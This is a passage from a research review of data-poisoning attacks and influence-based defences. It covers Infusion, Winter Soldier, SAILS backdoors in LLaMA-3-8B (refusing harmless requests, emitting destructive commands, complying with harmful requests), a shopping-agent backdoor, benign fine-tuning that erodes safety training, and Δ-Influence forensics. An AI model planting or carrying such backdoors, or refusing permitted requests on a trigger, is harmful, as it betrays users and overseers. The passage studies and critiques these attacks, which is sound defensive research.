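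The rises varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The effect was steadier in terms of odds, which the attack multiplied by about 170 in a typical run. That would raise a 0.1% probability of "ship" to about 15%, still well short of the top prediction, but it would raise a 5% probability to about 90%. So the attack mostly succeeds where the model's original prediction was already somewhat uncertain.

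Rosser and colleagues compared Infusion with three simpler attacks, in 50 runs each:

- Random noise of the same size on the photographs had almost no effect, so the computed direction of the edits matters.
- Replacing the single most influential training photograph with a copy of the test photograph, labelled as the target class, did much less than Infusion.
- Replacing all 100 selected photographs with such copies did more than Infusion overall, though Infusion came close in some runs.

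Rosser and colleagues call Infusion "competitive" with direct insertion, which is generous. A hundred edits have more effect than inserting one openly mislabelled copy and generally less than inserting 100. They tested no number in between, so it is hard to say how many copies would match the edits. The attacker gains concealment, because the edited photographs keep their correct labels and, according to Rosser and colleagues, the changes are imperceptible.

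Rosser and colleagues got clearly the strongest effect from editing the 100 photographs with the most negative scores. They also tried the 100 with the most positive scores, the 100 with the largest scores regardless of sign, 100 random photographs, and the last 100 in training order.

Rosser and colleagues also tested whether edits made on one kind of network work on another. They used a small ResNet, which has shortcuts between its layers, and a plain convolutional network, with three test photographs for each of the 100 pairings of true and target class. Edits transferred weakly and unevenly in both directions, but better from the plain network to the ResNet than the reverse. They often saw rises of 20 to 50 points across networks, compared with at most 10 for random noise, but their charts show the best rise for each pairing, so a typical rise was probably smaller.

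### The effect fades with longer training

The short retraining run favours the attacker by starting from a nearly finished clean model. Someone who poisons a public dataset can't arrange that, and the victim will usually train from scratch on the poisoned data.

Rosser and colleagues checked this by restarting the image classifier from earlier and earlier checkpoints, until they were repeating all ten passes. The effect generally weakened as the retraining got longer, even though the model saw the edited photographs more often. The attacker computed the edits for one setting of the parameters. A longer run passes through many other settings, where the same edits may push in less useful directions, and the clean examples have more time to counteract them. Rosser and colleagues similarly say that the model has more opportunity to recover and that the errors of a straight-line approximation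 accumulate.

Poisons with correct labels don't always fade. Those in Witches' Brew usually worked on newly trained networks, although Witches' Brew used about five times as many. Rosser and colleagues conclude there is no good evidence that current Infusion attacks would survive full pretraining or post-training (the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant).

They still see reason for concern, because an attacker needs only one combination of edits that works, while a defender has to guard against all of them. This is a fair point, but the attacker also has to know which combination will work, and that requires training a model to the end. They also suggest that an attacker could extend influence functions to cover the whole training process and choose edits whose effects will last, but they leave this to future work.

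### A cipher that shows where the attack gets a grip

Rosser and colleagues next trained a small transformer on Caesar ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "abba" becomes "bccb". The attacker tried to make the model use one shift when the prompt asked for another, and edited 100 of the 30,000 training examples to do so. That is 0.33% (the paper gives 0.03%, apparently a slip).

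The model had learned the task with near certainty, and the attack barely changed its predictions. In one run, the prompt specified a shift of 16 and the attacker wanted 9. Of all the wrong shifts, 9 gained the most, but the model's confidence in 16 barely fell.

Rosser and colleagues then tested every pairing of requested and wanted shifts in a 26-letter and a 29-letter alphabet, 1,517 runs in all. In the 26-letter alphabet, the attack worked better when the two shifts differed by an even number. In the 29-letter alphabet, it worked less well, and about equally badly whatever the difference.

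Rosser and colleagues base their explanation on earlier findings about how transformers do this sort of arithmetic. The networks tend to place the letters around several circles, with a different distance between consecutive letters on each circle. With 26 letters, one possible circle has a spacing of half a turn. Shifts of 4 and 6 land at the same point on that circle, so a model that uses it only partly separates them. No such circle exists for 29 letters, because 29 is prime. Rosser and colleagues hypothesise that the attack works through these existing patterns, and conclude that Infusion is best at amplifying what a model has already learned. The odds in the image experiment also fit this conclusion.

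### Why text resists gradient-based edits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness from 117 to 118 without visibly changing the photograph, but tokens 117 and 118 may be unrelated. The edit formula applies to small changes, and tokens can't be changed by small amounts. Testing every replacement is also impractical, because a story of 248 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,257, allows about 12.5 million single replacements and far more combinations.

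One way round this is to edit the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model looks up for each token. These can change smoothly, and Rosser and colleagues edited them directly in the cipher experiments. They acknowledge that a real attacker couldn't do this. A dataset contains text, and an edited embedding usually doesn't correspond to any token.

For ordinary text, Rosser and colleagues let each position in a document hold a mixture of tokens. A position that starts as 100% "bird" might become 55% "bird" and 45% "bee". The model can process this by averaging the embeddings, so the attacker can improve the mixture in small steps. The attacker must then choose a single token for each position, normally the one with the largest share. Here the position would go back to "bird" and the edit would be lost. If "bee" had reached 55%, a whole word would change, and the influence formula can't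 reliably predict the effect of such a large change. Rosser and colleagues limited how mixed each position could be, which makes the final rounding less drastic, but an edit still has to replace one whole word with another.

They name two further handicaps. Influence estimates are less accurate for larger models, and the attacker controls a smaller share of the data. In their language experiment, the edited documents made up 0.16% of the text in the retraining run but only about 0.005% of the whole dataset.

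### Cats and bees

The language experiment used GPT-Neo-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters, and TinyStories, a collection of 2.12 million simple stories. The attacker wanted the model to predict one animal where another was correct, for example "cat" instead of "bee". Rosser and colleagues measured the log-probability of the wrong animal minus that of the right one, summed over every place the right one appeared in a set of held-out stories. For each pair of animals, they edited 100 stories and repeated the last 1,000 steps of training.

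The measurement improved for most of the 90 pairs of different animals. The attack was fairly specific, because the probability of the wanted animal rose more than the probabilities of the eight animals not involved. But the wanted animal overtook the correct one at only about 0.1% of positions, so a reader of the model's stories would probably not notice the difference. The test was also easy, because the retraining run was short and the proxy was identical to the victim's model.

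The edits changed about 19 tokens per story, or 10% of the text. Rosser and colleagues print one edited story, about a cat watching birds in a spinning cage. It now opens "Once upon a stern there one", and "bee" and "hive" replace several of the original words. It is not obvious why adding bees should make the model predict "cat", but perhaps it is because the later sentences still mention the cat, so the model trains on "cat" following a passage full of bees.

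### Would a filter catch the edits?

Rosser and colleagues suggest that attacks like theirs may get past filters that look at the surface of the training data, such as toxicity classifiers and perplexity filters. The claim is more plausible for one of these two than for the other.

A toxicity classifier looks for offensive or harmful content, so it would have nothing to detect if an attacker could make a model behave harmfully by editing harmless stories. However, the experiments did not test this. They pushed the model towards an animal whose name was a common word in the stories.

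Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and a perplexity filter discards text that scores too high. Such a filter is meant to catch text like a story that opens "Once upon a stern", and a person would notice the odd wording at once. The edits to photographs may well be invisible, but the printed story is no evidence that the edits to text are.

The closest evidence on filters comes from *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), which uses a form of poisoning to let the owner of a dataset prove that someone trained a language model on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a random response. As in Witches' Brew, the owner then crafts texts whose gradient points in the same direction as the secret pair's, so that a model trained on them learns the response without ever seeing the pair itself. Like Rosser and colleagues, Bouaziz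 and colleagues optimised mixtures of tokens, but they sampled from the mixtures at each step so that the optimisation took some account of the final choice of tokens.

Bouaziz and colleagues tested these poisons by training models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which the poisons made up less than 0.005%. The models ranked the secret response among their most likely continuations far more often than chance could explain, and their scores on standard benchmarks did not drop. So poisons crafted with gradients can still work after a full pretraining run, even in text. The task was probably easier than Infusion's, though, because hardly anything else in the training data affects what a model learns about a string of random tokens, whereas every clean sentence about bees makes it harder to get the model to say "cat".

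When Bouaziz and colleagues ran an ordinary text-quality classifier over the data, it marked every poison as low quality. The sample they print is nearly all nonsense. Infusion leaves about 90% of a story unchanged, so its edits might be harder to catch, but they also lack fluency. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* introduces a way to measure whether injected text survives crawling, extraction and filtering. A similar test would help show whether filters would catch Infusion's edits.

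### Letting a language model write the poison

An attacker can avoid garbled text by using influence only to choose which examples to edit and having a language model rewrite them. Two years before Infusion, Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, used this approach against models that summarise groups of documents. They fine-tuned BART, T5 and Pegasus on 2,000 training pairs, each consisting of source documents and a summary, and found the most influential pairs with a method based on DataInf. They left the documents unchanged and replaced the summaries, using GPT-3.5 to reverse the sentiment in one version of the attack and GPT-2 to add toxic content in the other.

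They poisoned 50 to 1,000 of the 2,000 pairs, or 2.5% to 50%. With reversed summaries, poisoning 5% of the pairs made only a slight difference, while poisoning 30% strongly changed the behaviour of all three models. They also used one model to select the pairs to poison, then trained other models on the poisoned data. The table shows some of the results for pairs selected with BART, given as the share of test summaries whose sentiment was the reverse of the source's.

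| Dataset and poison | Model trained | 10% poisoned | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, reversed summaries | T5 | 23% | 80% | 89% | 94% |
| News, reversed summaries | Pegasus | 19% | 64% | 83% | 88% |
| Scientific papers, reversed summaries | T5 | 9% | 58% | 77% | 86% |
| News, toxic summaries | T5 | 5% | 8% | 38% | 78% |

Toxic summaries reversed fewer sentiments, probably because the toxic content came at the end and left the rest of the summary intact. But at 15% poison or more, the models' own summaries had an average toxicity score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.68 for the poisoned summaries.

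The attack also caused the models to copy sentences from the documents instead of writing their own summaries, a side effect that Thota and Nilizadeh could not explain. The copying started at 7.5% poison in BART and at 10% in the other two models.

These effects are far larger than Infusion's on text, but the attacker also had far more power. Poisoning 20% of a dataset is a lot of rewriting, and anyone who compared a reversed summary with its source would see that it was wrong. The results also don't show how much influence contributed, because Thota and Nilizadeh's evaluation has no control group of randomly chosen pairs. A model that learns from hundreds of reversed summaries might well reverse its own however the attacker picked them. In later work, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* defends summarisation models against poisoning, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* compares rewritten answers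 with random controls in four language models.

No independent replication of Infusion appears to have been published by October 2026. A notable successor, *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026), trains a language model to write the training data. This generator paraphrases Wikipedia articles, and a second model, the target, trains on the paraphrases. The method then computes a metagradient for each paraphrase, which is how much the attacker's measurement of the target would change if that paraphrase had counted for slightly more in training. The metagradient serves as the generator's reward, so the generator learns to write paraphrases that score well. Because a paraphrase's weight in training can vary smoothly, the method never has to make a small change to a token, which is discrete.

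Thrush and colleagues chose strange targets to test how much control this gives. In one experiment, training GPT-2, an older language model, on the paraphrases for 96 steps changed its weights so that a 21 by 21 block formed a QR code that a phone could scan. In a smaller version, which drew the number 67, the paraphrases still looked like normal paraphrases of Wikipedia. In another experiment, the measurement was the target model's loss on text in German, Spanish, French or Italian, and the generator learned to write in that language although its prompt never mentioned translation.

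The reward worked only when the calculation followed Adam, the optimiser (the rule for updating parameters) that most language models use. It failed with plain gradient descent, even after Thrush and colleagues tuned the learning rate. For a single step of plain gradient descent, the metagradient is the product of two gradients, which is the rough version of influence that leaves out the Hessian. The result is therefore evidence against that approximation, but weaker evidence about EK-FAC, which they did not test.

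Thrush and colleagues warn that attackers could use the method to craft subtle poisons. In their experiments, however, the target model trained only on the generator's text, an advantage a poisoner would rarely have. For the QR code, that text consisted of 98,304 paraphrases in each round. A few hundred such paraphrases among millions of clean documents might have a much weaker effect, but Thrush and colleagues did not test that case.

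## How much does the choice of examples to poison matter?

Most of the attacks described so far involve both choosing which examples to poison and working out how to alter them. Infusion, for instance, took the 100 photographs at one end of an influence ranking and edited their pixels. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) studied the choice on its own. Within each test, they altered every poisoned example in the same way, by adding a trigger to the request and replacing the answer with a fixed response. When they held the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples constant, attack success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they poisoned.

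They planted three backdoors in LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. When the trigger appeared, the model was supposed to refuse a harmless request, output a destructive computer command, or agree to a harmful request. Each attack used between two and nine poisoned examples from a pool of 800 or 900 candidates. In the larger version of the refusal test, the best set they found succeeded 80% of the time, while choosing purely by influence score succeeded as little as 3% of the time.

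### Why ranking examples one by one can fail

Nobody can test every set, because there are about 10²¹ ways to pick nine examples from 900. The obvious shortcut is to score each candidate separately and take the top few. Muhamed and colleagues identify two ways this can go wrong. Precision loss is error in the score itself, when an example's estimated effect differs from its real one. Additivity loss comes from adding the scores up, because examples can strengthen or weaken each other. They write the attack success of a set S as

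R(S) = c + Σ aᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ + …

The first sum runs over the examples in S and the second over the pairs. The term aᵢ is what example i contributes on its own, and bᵢⱼ is the change in the combined contribution when i and j are both included. The two examples are redundant if bᵢⱼ is negative and complementary if it is positive. Ranking examples one by one leaves out all the bᵢⱼ terms.

Suppose an attacker can add two of four examples, A to D, and the attack never succeeds if none are added. A and B both ask for a summary of a news story, C asks for a recipe, and D asks for help with algebra. Added alone, they would raise the attack's success rate by 20, 18, 12 and 10 percentage points, respectively. These numbers and the interactions in the table are invented.

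| Pair | Sum of separate effects | Interaction | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 38 | −15 | 23% |
| A and C | 32 | −2 | 30% |
| C and D | 22 | +13 | 35% |

Examples A and B are redundant because both teach the model to react to the trigger in requests about news. C and D have little in common, so together they teach it to react to the trigger in requests on any topic. Ranking the examples by score selects A and B, a pair that does 12 points worse than C and D, even though all four scores are exactly right.

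Now suppose the estimator wrongly gives C a score of 19 instead of 12. The ranking then picks A and C, and attack success rises to 30%. So a less accurate score can happen to produce a better choice. Better estimators should usually help, but even a very accurate one, such as the recent method MAGIC, can only reduce precision loss.

Muhamed and colleagues found both problems in practice. To check precision, they poisoned the data with each candidate alone and compared the measured effects with the scores from TRAK. The rank correlation was 0.52 for the refusal backdoor, 0.23 for the command backdoor and −0.17 for the compliance backdoor, where the candidates TRAK scored highest were among the worst. TRAK's top five included one of the five strongest examples for the command backdoor and none for the other two.

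To test whether the effects of individual examples add up, the researchers combined the four refusal examples with the strongest measured effects, which removes the precision problem. These four succeeded 49% of the time. Another set of four, built by testing every possible addition at each step, reached 76%, while four copies of the best single example reached 0%.

The examples must interact, because the four strongest did much worse than the set that reached 76%. If their effects simply added up until they crossed a threshold, the four strongest would have done at least as well as any other four. The model's answer does change only when the attacker's response becomes more likely than the alternatives, so several poisons may make that response more likely without changing the answer. That could explain why the set that reached 76% had scored 0% with two examples and 33% with three.

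### Learning to score whole sets

SAILS, the method Muhamed and colleagues propose, predicts the strength of a whole set instead of adding up separate scores for its examples. The attacker first fine-tunes the model on each of a few hundred random sets and measures each set's strength. A small text model then learns to predict that strength from the text of all the examples in a set. It can score hundreds of thousands of new sets quickly, so the attacker fine-tunes only on a short list of mostly the highest-scoring sets, plus a few random ones. The attacker adds those results to the text model's training data, repeats the process, and finally keeps the set that did best in an actual test.

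The text model therefore only has to get one strong set onto the short list, not identify the best one. Muhamed and colleagues prove that if its predictions are never off by more than η, the best set on the list is at most 2η worse than the best set it scored. With errors of up to 5 points, for example, the attacker would lose at most 10 points.

Unlike influence methods, SAILS doesn't need access to the model's gradients. It worked even on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model that the researchers could fine-tune and test only through an online service. With 200 training runs, it reached 72% on the refusal task, while random pairs of poisons averaged 16% and the best of 200 random pairs reached 46%. The drawback is that SAILS needs many training runs. The main experiments used 1,500 per backdoor, which Muhamed and colleagues estimate would cost $75 to $150 in rented computing, though most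 of the benefit came from the first 500.

### Influence against random choice

The table gives attack success in the smaller version of the three tests. For every row except the random average, the researchers tested several sets and kept the best.

| How the poisons were chosen | Training runs | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK with similarity of internal representations | 10 | 42% | 47% | 31% | 40% |
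| TRAK | 10 | 37% | 57% | 0% | 31% |
| Influence function with curvature | 10 | 38% | 52% | 0% | 30% |
| Gradient dot product | 10 | 19% | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 10 | 25% | 32% | 12% | 23% |
| Random, average set | 1,500 | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Random, best set | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| TRAK with similarity, more runs | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| SAILS | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

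Muhamed and colleagues report that SAILS beat the best influence method on each backdoor by an average of 30 points. On compliance, the best method was a variant of TRAK, which reached 41%. But SAILS had 1,500 training runs and the influence methods had ten. When the researchers also gave TRAK with similarity 1,500 runs, the gap shrank to 21 points.

With that many runs, the influence ranking was no better on average than drawing 1,500 sets at random and keeping the best. It was better on refusal but worse on the other two. The table isn't a fair comparison for an attacker who can do only a few runs, because it compares the best of ten influence-ranked sets with the average random set.

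In the larger version of the tests, the best of ten random sets averaged 34% across the three backdoors. Among nine influence and gradient methods choosing from the whole pool, only a combination of many TRAK rankings did better, averaging 38%. Plain TRAK averaged 30%. A greedy form of TRAK, which recalculates the scores after each pick, averaged 49%, but only when the researchers took the better of two versions for each backdoor.

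SAILS averaged 69% in these larger tests, using a text model trained on the smaller tests. It beat greedy TRAK by a wide margin on refusal (80% against 48%) but only slightly on compliance (58% against 56%). Training the text model took about as much computing as 110 extra full-size runs. With the same total computing, an attacker could have tested 120 random sets, the best of which averaged 52%.

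The choice of poisons also mattered outside chat. In a test on generating computer commands from plain requests, SAILS reached 67%, the best random set 47% and TRAK 28%, though TRAK again had only ten runs. In another test, the poisons were meant to make a shopping agent buy one expensive product whenever a customer asked for a certain type of item. More than half of 750 random pairs of poisons never worked, but the best pair worked 84% of the time, and SAILS reached 91%.

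### Why a higher score can mean a weaker attack

Influence scores can be a poor guide to choosing poisons, even when there are more candidates to choose from. Muhamed and colleagues expanded the candidate pool for an attack on a small language model, SmolLM-360M, from 900 examples to 50,000. The total TRAK score of the chosen poisons rose, but attack success fell from 36% to 16%. The larger pool contained all the original candidates, so the sets that had worked before were still available, but the ranking no longer selected them.

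Precision loss explains part of this. A candidate can score very high because it is very effective or because its effect is overestimated. Extreme errors are more likely to occur in a larger pool of candidates, and choosing the highest scores selects for those errors. Muhamed and colleagues call this a Goodhart effect, after the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

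Redundancy can make the selected examples less effective. A large pool is more likely to contain many similar examples with similarly high scores, and an additive score counts each one in full. In the larger refusal test, plain TRAK stayed between 3% and 6% regardless of pool size. When the researchers penalised candidates for resembling those already chosen, the best result was 76%, close to the 80% that SAILS reached, so redundancy probably explains most of plain TRAK's poor performance on that backdoor. On the command backdoor, the same penalty reached only 49%, against 69% for SAILS. Choosing only for variety did worse on refusal than plain TRAK.

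Rewriting the examples to raise their scores was just as unreliable. Muhamed and colleagues changed one poison in a set word by word, keeping only changes that increased its TRAK score, until the score had roughly doubled. Attack success rose from 38% to 69% on the refusal backdoor but stayed between 9% and 13% on the other two. SAILS has the same weakness. When the researchers searched too aggressively for sets that its text model rated highly, attack success could fall to single digits, so SAILS tests its short list with real training runs.

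### When do group effects add up?

Earlier evidence was more favourable to adding up influence scores. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regression classifiers on five datasets. For each dataset, they formed 1,700 groups of training examples, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the data, and retrained without each group in turn. To make the estimates as inaccurate as possible, they built many of the groups from similar examples or from examples with high influence on the same test input. The summed scores still ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99.

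This is compatible with the backdoor results. A logistic regression has a single best solution, and Koh and colleagues left open whether the pattern holds for neural networks. They also constructed artificial cases in which the summed influence had the wrong sign, so the good ranking depends on properties of real datasets that they couldn't fully explain. And a high correlation over 1,700 groups is weak evidence about the single top-ranked group, which an attacker would use.

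The summed scores were much worse at predicting the size of an effect. They usually underestimated the effect of removing a group, and Koh and colleagues note that they tend to overestimate the effect of adding one. Both errors come from the change in curvature that also made the estimate for deleting the 10 from five numbers inaccurate. As similar examples are removed, less data constrains the model, so each further removal changes it more, while each further addition changes it less.

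Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give an exact formula for identical examples in linear regression. Let h be an example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the fitted line depends on it. Removing all c copies of the example has

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. With four copies and a leverage of 0.2, that is 3.2/0.2 = 16 times the effect, where simple addition would give four. For adding copies, the same algebra gives c(1 + h) / (1 + ch), where h now describes how strongly the existing data would let a new example move the line. With the same numbers, four new copies have only about 2.7 times the effect of one.

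Hu and colleagues prove that ranking examples by their individual effects can fail even in linear regression. A cluster of examples with modest separate effects can have a large joint effect, which they call amplification. The two examples with the largest effects can also partly cancel, so that removing both changes the prediction less than removing one. In their experiments, including some with neural networks, it worked better to pick one example, recalculate all the scores without it, and then pick the next.

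Recalculating still has a weakness, because the first pick is final. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) illustrates this with a line fitted through five points, where the aim is to find the three points whose removal changes the slope most. The step-by-step method first takes the point with the largest effect on its own, but the best three don't include that point.

For this kind of problem, with a single slope, Konrad and Kuschnig found an exact solution. Removing a set S changes the slope by W(S)/G(S), where W(S) is the total pull of the removed points and G(S) is the curvature that remains. The same rule applies to means. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4, so the 4 and the 10 lie 0 and 6 above it. Removing both leaves three numbers and lowers the mean by (0 + 6)/3 = 2.

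W and the curvature that a set takes away are both sums over the set's points, but their ratio is not. The method therefore guesses the ratio, η, and scores each point as its pull plus η times its curvature. It takes the highest-scoring points, calculates their true ratio, uses that as the next guess, and stops when the set no longer changes. Each round only ranks points one by one, yet the final set is the best possible. Checking every way to remove ten points from 100 would take about 200 days at a million sets a second. The method depends on all the interactions passing through one denominator, and a neural network should not be expected to be that simple.

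Some poisons also depend less on each other than the backdoor results might suggest. *MetaPoison* (2020), which crafts poisons by differentiating through a few training steps, tested whether poisoned photographs crafted as a group still work when some are missing. A sample of 500 from a group of 5,000 worked better than 500 crafted as a complete set. An attacker might still succeed if only some of the poisons reach the training data.

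### Choosing backdoor images by what the model forgets

Before *Pick Your Poison*, researchers had looked for good backdoor examples in image models without using influence functions. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2022) counts how often a model forgets each poisoned example during training, meaning it gets the example right at one point and wrong later. The examples it forgets most often contribute most to the backdoor.

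The attacker can count how often an example is forgotten only if it is included in a trial training run. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) discusses the resulting dilemma over how many poisons to include. If the trial includes only twice as many as the attacker needs, most of the pool is never tested. A much larger trial doesn't solve the problem either, because in the 2022 experiments, adding more poisons made the trigger so easy to learn that the number of often-forgotten examples barely changed. The 2022 method instead alternates between filtering a small trial set and updating it, but an example's score still depends on which other poisons are present.

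The best examples to poison also depend on what the attacker wants. Muhamed and colleagues used the same pool and the same trigger for the refusal and command backdoors, but none of the ten examples most typical of the best refusal sets appeared in the best command sets. They kept each trigger fixed, but they expect the trigger to matter too and suggest optimising it together with the poisons.

### Harmless examples that weaken safety training

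Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and customers often fine-tune those models further on their own data. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) warns that fine-tuning on small sets of benign examples can significantly weaken this safety training, so an attacker may not need a trigger or a bad answer. Its method for finding such examples uses a set of harmful ones as a reference point, and the experiments covered three Llama chat models and one Gemma model.

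*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) looks for outliers by self-influence, an example's influence on its own loss. With TracIn's product of two gradients, the score is

Self-Inf(z) = ∇L(z) · ∇L(z)

Self-influence is the squared length of an example's gradient. An example with the gradient (3, 4) scores 25, while one with the gradient (0.6, 0.8) scores 1, although both push the model in the same direction. So self-influence picks out examples that would move the model a long way, whether or not they move it towards harmful answers. As the paper's title states, fine-tuning on such outliers severely damages safety, perhaps because any large change to the model can disturb what it learned in safety training.

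Someone reading these examples would find nothing wrong with them. But a defender could calculate the same scores, much as Koh and Liang did for their emails, and examine or remove the highest-scoring examples before fine-tuning.

### What tests with random poisons miss

Researchers usually test a model's resistance to backdoors with randomly chosen poisons. In the smaller refusal test, 82% of random sets never produced the attacker's response. At that rate, five random sets would all score 0% more than a third of the time, and a tester might conclude that the model was safe. SAILS found a set of the same size that worked 72% of the time. Muhamed and colleagues therefore argue that a claim about vulnerability should state how much effort the simulated attacker put into choosing the poisons. Choosing them by influence isn't enough to make the test a worst case, since sets chosen that way often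 did no better than random ones.

The better a real attacker can imitate the victim's training, the closer they could get to that worst case. Muhamed and colleagues took sets that SAILS had chosen for LLaMA-3-8B and tried them on nine other models, where they had only a modest advantage over random sets. The best of ten SAILS sets beat the best of ten random sets on six of the nine models for refusal, four for the command backdoor and six for compliance.

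SAILS did not test its poisons against any defence designed to find or neutralise them. The closest test was doubling the amount of clean data. This reduced attack success to 0% for all three backdoors when the model processed the whole dataset at every training step. With small random batches, which are more common in practice, attack success was still as high as 71% in some runs. SAILS also did not try to hide its poisons. All the poisons in a set had the same fixed response, so a simple search for repeated responses might have found them.

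## Can one bad output be traced to the examples that caused it?

Suppose a classifier calls a stop sign a speed limit sign, and its owner suspects poisoning. For small image classifiers, one such mistake can be enough to find the training examples behind it, although the owner will usually discard many innocent examples too. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Use the wrong output as the measurement, for example the probability of "speed limit" on that photograph.
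2. Score every training example for its influence on the measurement.
3. Flag the examples that did the most to produce the wrong answer.
4. Remove them and retrain.
5. Test the new model on the same input, on other inputs with the same trigger if there are any, and on ordinary inputs.

The ordinary inputs matter because a defender can stop almost any attack by throwing away enough data. Step 3 is the hard part because plain influence scores often identify the wrong examples.

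### Why plain ranking often fails

In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tried the procedure with EK-FAC and TRAK on ResNet-18, a common image network. In one test, they used Witches' Brew to poison 500 of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. TRAK flagged about half the dataset and caught about half the poisons, no better than flagging at random. EK-FAC did slightly worse than random, flagging over a fifth of the photographs to catch 17% of the poisons. Against an attack with a trigger, EK-FAC caught all 500 poisons but also flagged roughly 16,700 clean photographs.

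One likely reason is that influence scores favour examples the model fits badly. By the end of training, a network that has learned a backdoor well fits the poisons well, so an odd clean photograph can outscore them even if it has little to do with the mistake. (Renormalised influence, a variant that divides out the gradient's size, is one response to this.)

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) give another reason in *Poison Forensics*. A poisoning attack usually needs a critical mass of poisoned examples, and each one contributes little, so scoring examples one at a time is a poor way to find them. When they used ordinary influence functions to trace a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model, precision and recall were both below 69%, even though a tenth of the training data was poisoned. On ImageNet, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

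### Scoring the same photograph twice

Δ-Influence, the method that Li and colleagues propose, looks at how each training example's score changes when the defender alters the test input. An alteration has two parts. The defender replaces the wrong label with a random one, and also changes the image with a standard operation such as blurring, rotating, flipping or inverting the colours. For each alteration *j*, the defender recomputes the influence of every training example *i* and takes the difference:

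ΔInfl(i, j) = influence on the altered test input − influence on the original test input

A high influence here means that the example made the given label more likely. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, but the results only make sense this way round.)

Poisons lose influence under nearly every alteration, which Li and colleagues call influence collapse. The influence of most clean examples changes much less, and some gain influence. The reason is easier to see in just the last layer of a network with three classes (cat, dog and frog), ignoring curvature. There, a training photograph's influence on the output for another photograph is the similarity of their features in the layers below multiplied by how well their errors match. An error is the model's probabilities minus the correct ones.

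Suppose an attacker has taught the model to call a dog a cat if the photograph contains a trigger. On the test photograph, the model assigns a probability of 80% to "cat" and 20% to "dog". The error against the label "cat" is (−0.2, 0.2, 0), in the order cat, dog, frog. A poisoned training photograph with the same trigger has the same error, so the match is (−0.2)² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the defender relabels the test photograph as a frog, its error becomes (0.8, 0.2, −1), and the match with the poison falls to −0.16 + 0.04 = −0.12. The table compares this poison with two clean photographs that have errors of similar size. All the numbers are invented.

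| Training photograph | Similarity to test photograph | Influence, label "cat" | Influence, label "frog" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison labelled "cat" | 1 | 0.080 | −0.120 | −0.200 |
| Clean cat | 0.1 | 0.008 | −0.012 | −0.020 |
| Clean frog | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.024 | +0.020 |

The poison drops ten times as far as the clean cat because only the poison shares the trigger with the test photograph. But a clean cat that looked very similar to the test photograph would also drop a long way, so changing the label alone would not distinguish it from a poison.

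Blurring or rotating the test photograph helps with these cases. This can raise or lower a clean photograph's score, because its resemblance to the test photograph may depend on details such as the pose or the background. The poison's score should fall either way, because the new label makes its influence negative if the trigger survives, and its influence shrinks towards zero if the trigger doesn't survive.

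The defender therefore uses several alterations and flags a training example only if its influence drops by more than a set threshold in nearly all of them. Li and colleagues usually allowed one exception. Suppose there are eight alterations, and a clean example's influence has an even chance of dropping far enough in each. The chance that it does so in at least seven is 9 in 256, or 3.5%. Among 49,500 clean photographs, that would be about 1,700 false alarms. This estimate is rough because real alterations are not independent, but it shows how a strict rule can still flag more clean photographs than poisons.

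Li and colleagues also tested each part of the alteration separately. In one backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, changing only the label caught every poison at 6.3% precision. Changing only the image raised precision to 28.9% but caught 26% of the poisons. Changing both caught all of them at 13.3% precision. So the label change was mainly responsible for finding the poisons, and the image change mainly reduced false alarms.

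### How well it works

The main experiments used three attacks:

- BadNet puts a small black checkerboard patch in the corner of a photograph and changes the label.
- The frequency trigger spreads a faint pattern over the whole photograph and also changes the label. Its designers made the pattern hard to detect both in the image and in its frequency spectrum.
- Witches' Brew keeps the labels correct and makes the network misclassify one chosen photograph.

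Li and colleagues ran each attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has the same number of photographs but 100 classes. They compared Δ-Influence with EK-FAC, TRAK and three detectors that don't use the bad output. Activation clustering splits each class into groups by the network's internal activations and treats a small separate group as poisoned. Spectral signatures flag examples whose activations stand out along the main direction of variation in their class. The third detector checks a photograph's frequency spectrum for suspicious patterns.

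Each cell in the table gives precision and then recall, in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Attack and number of poisons | Δ-Influence | EK-FAC | TRAK | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Frequency detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger (500) | 13.3 / 100 | 2.9 / 100 | 1.4 / 70.6 | 2.2 / 99.1 | 1.3 / 88.3 | 0.4 / 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew (500) | 3.3 / 19.4 | 0.8 / 17.4 | 1.0 / 49.8 | 2.1 / 93.4 | 1.4 / 96.8 | 10.2 / 93.6 |
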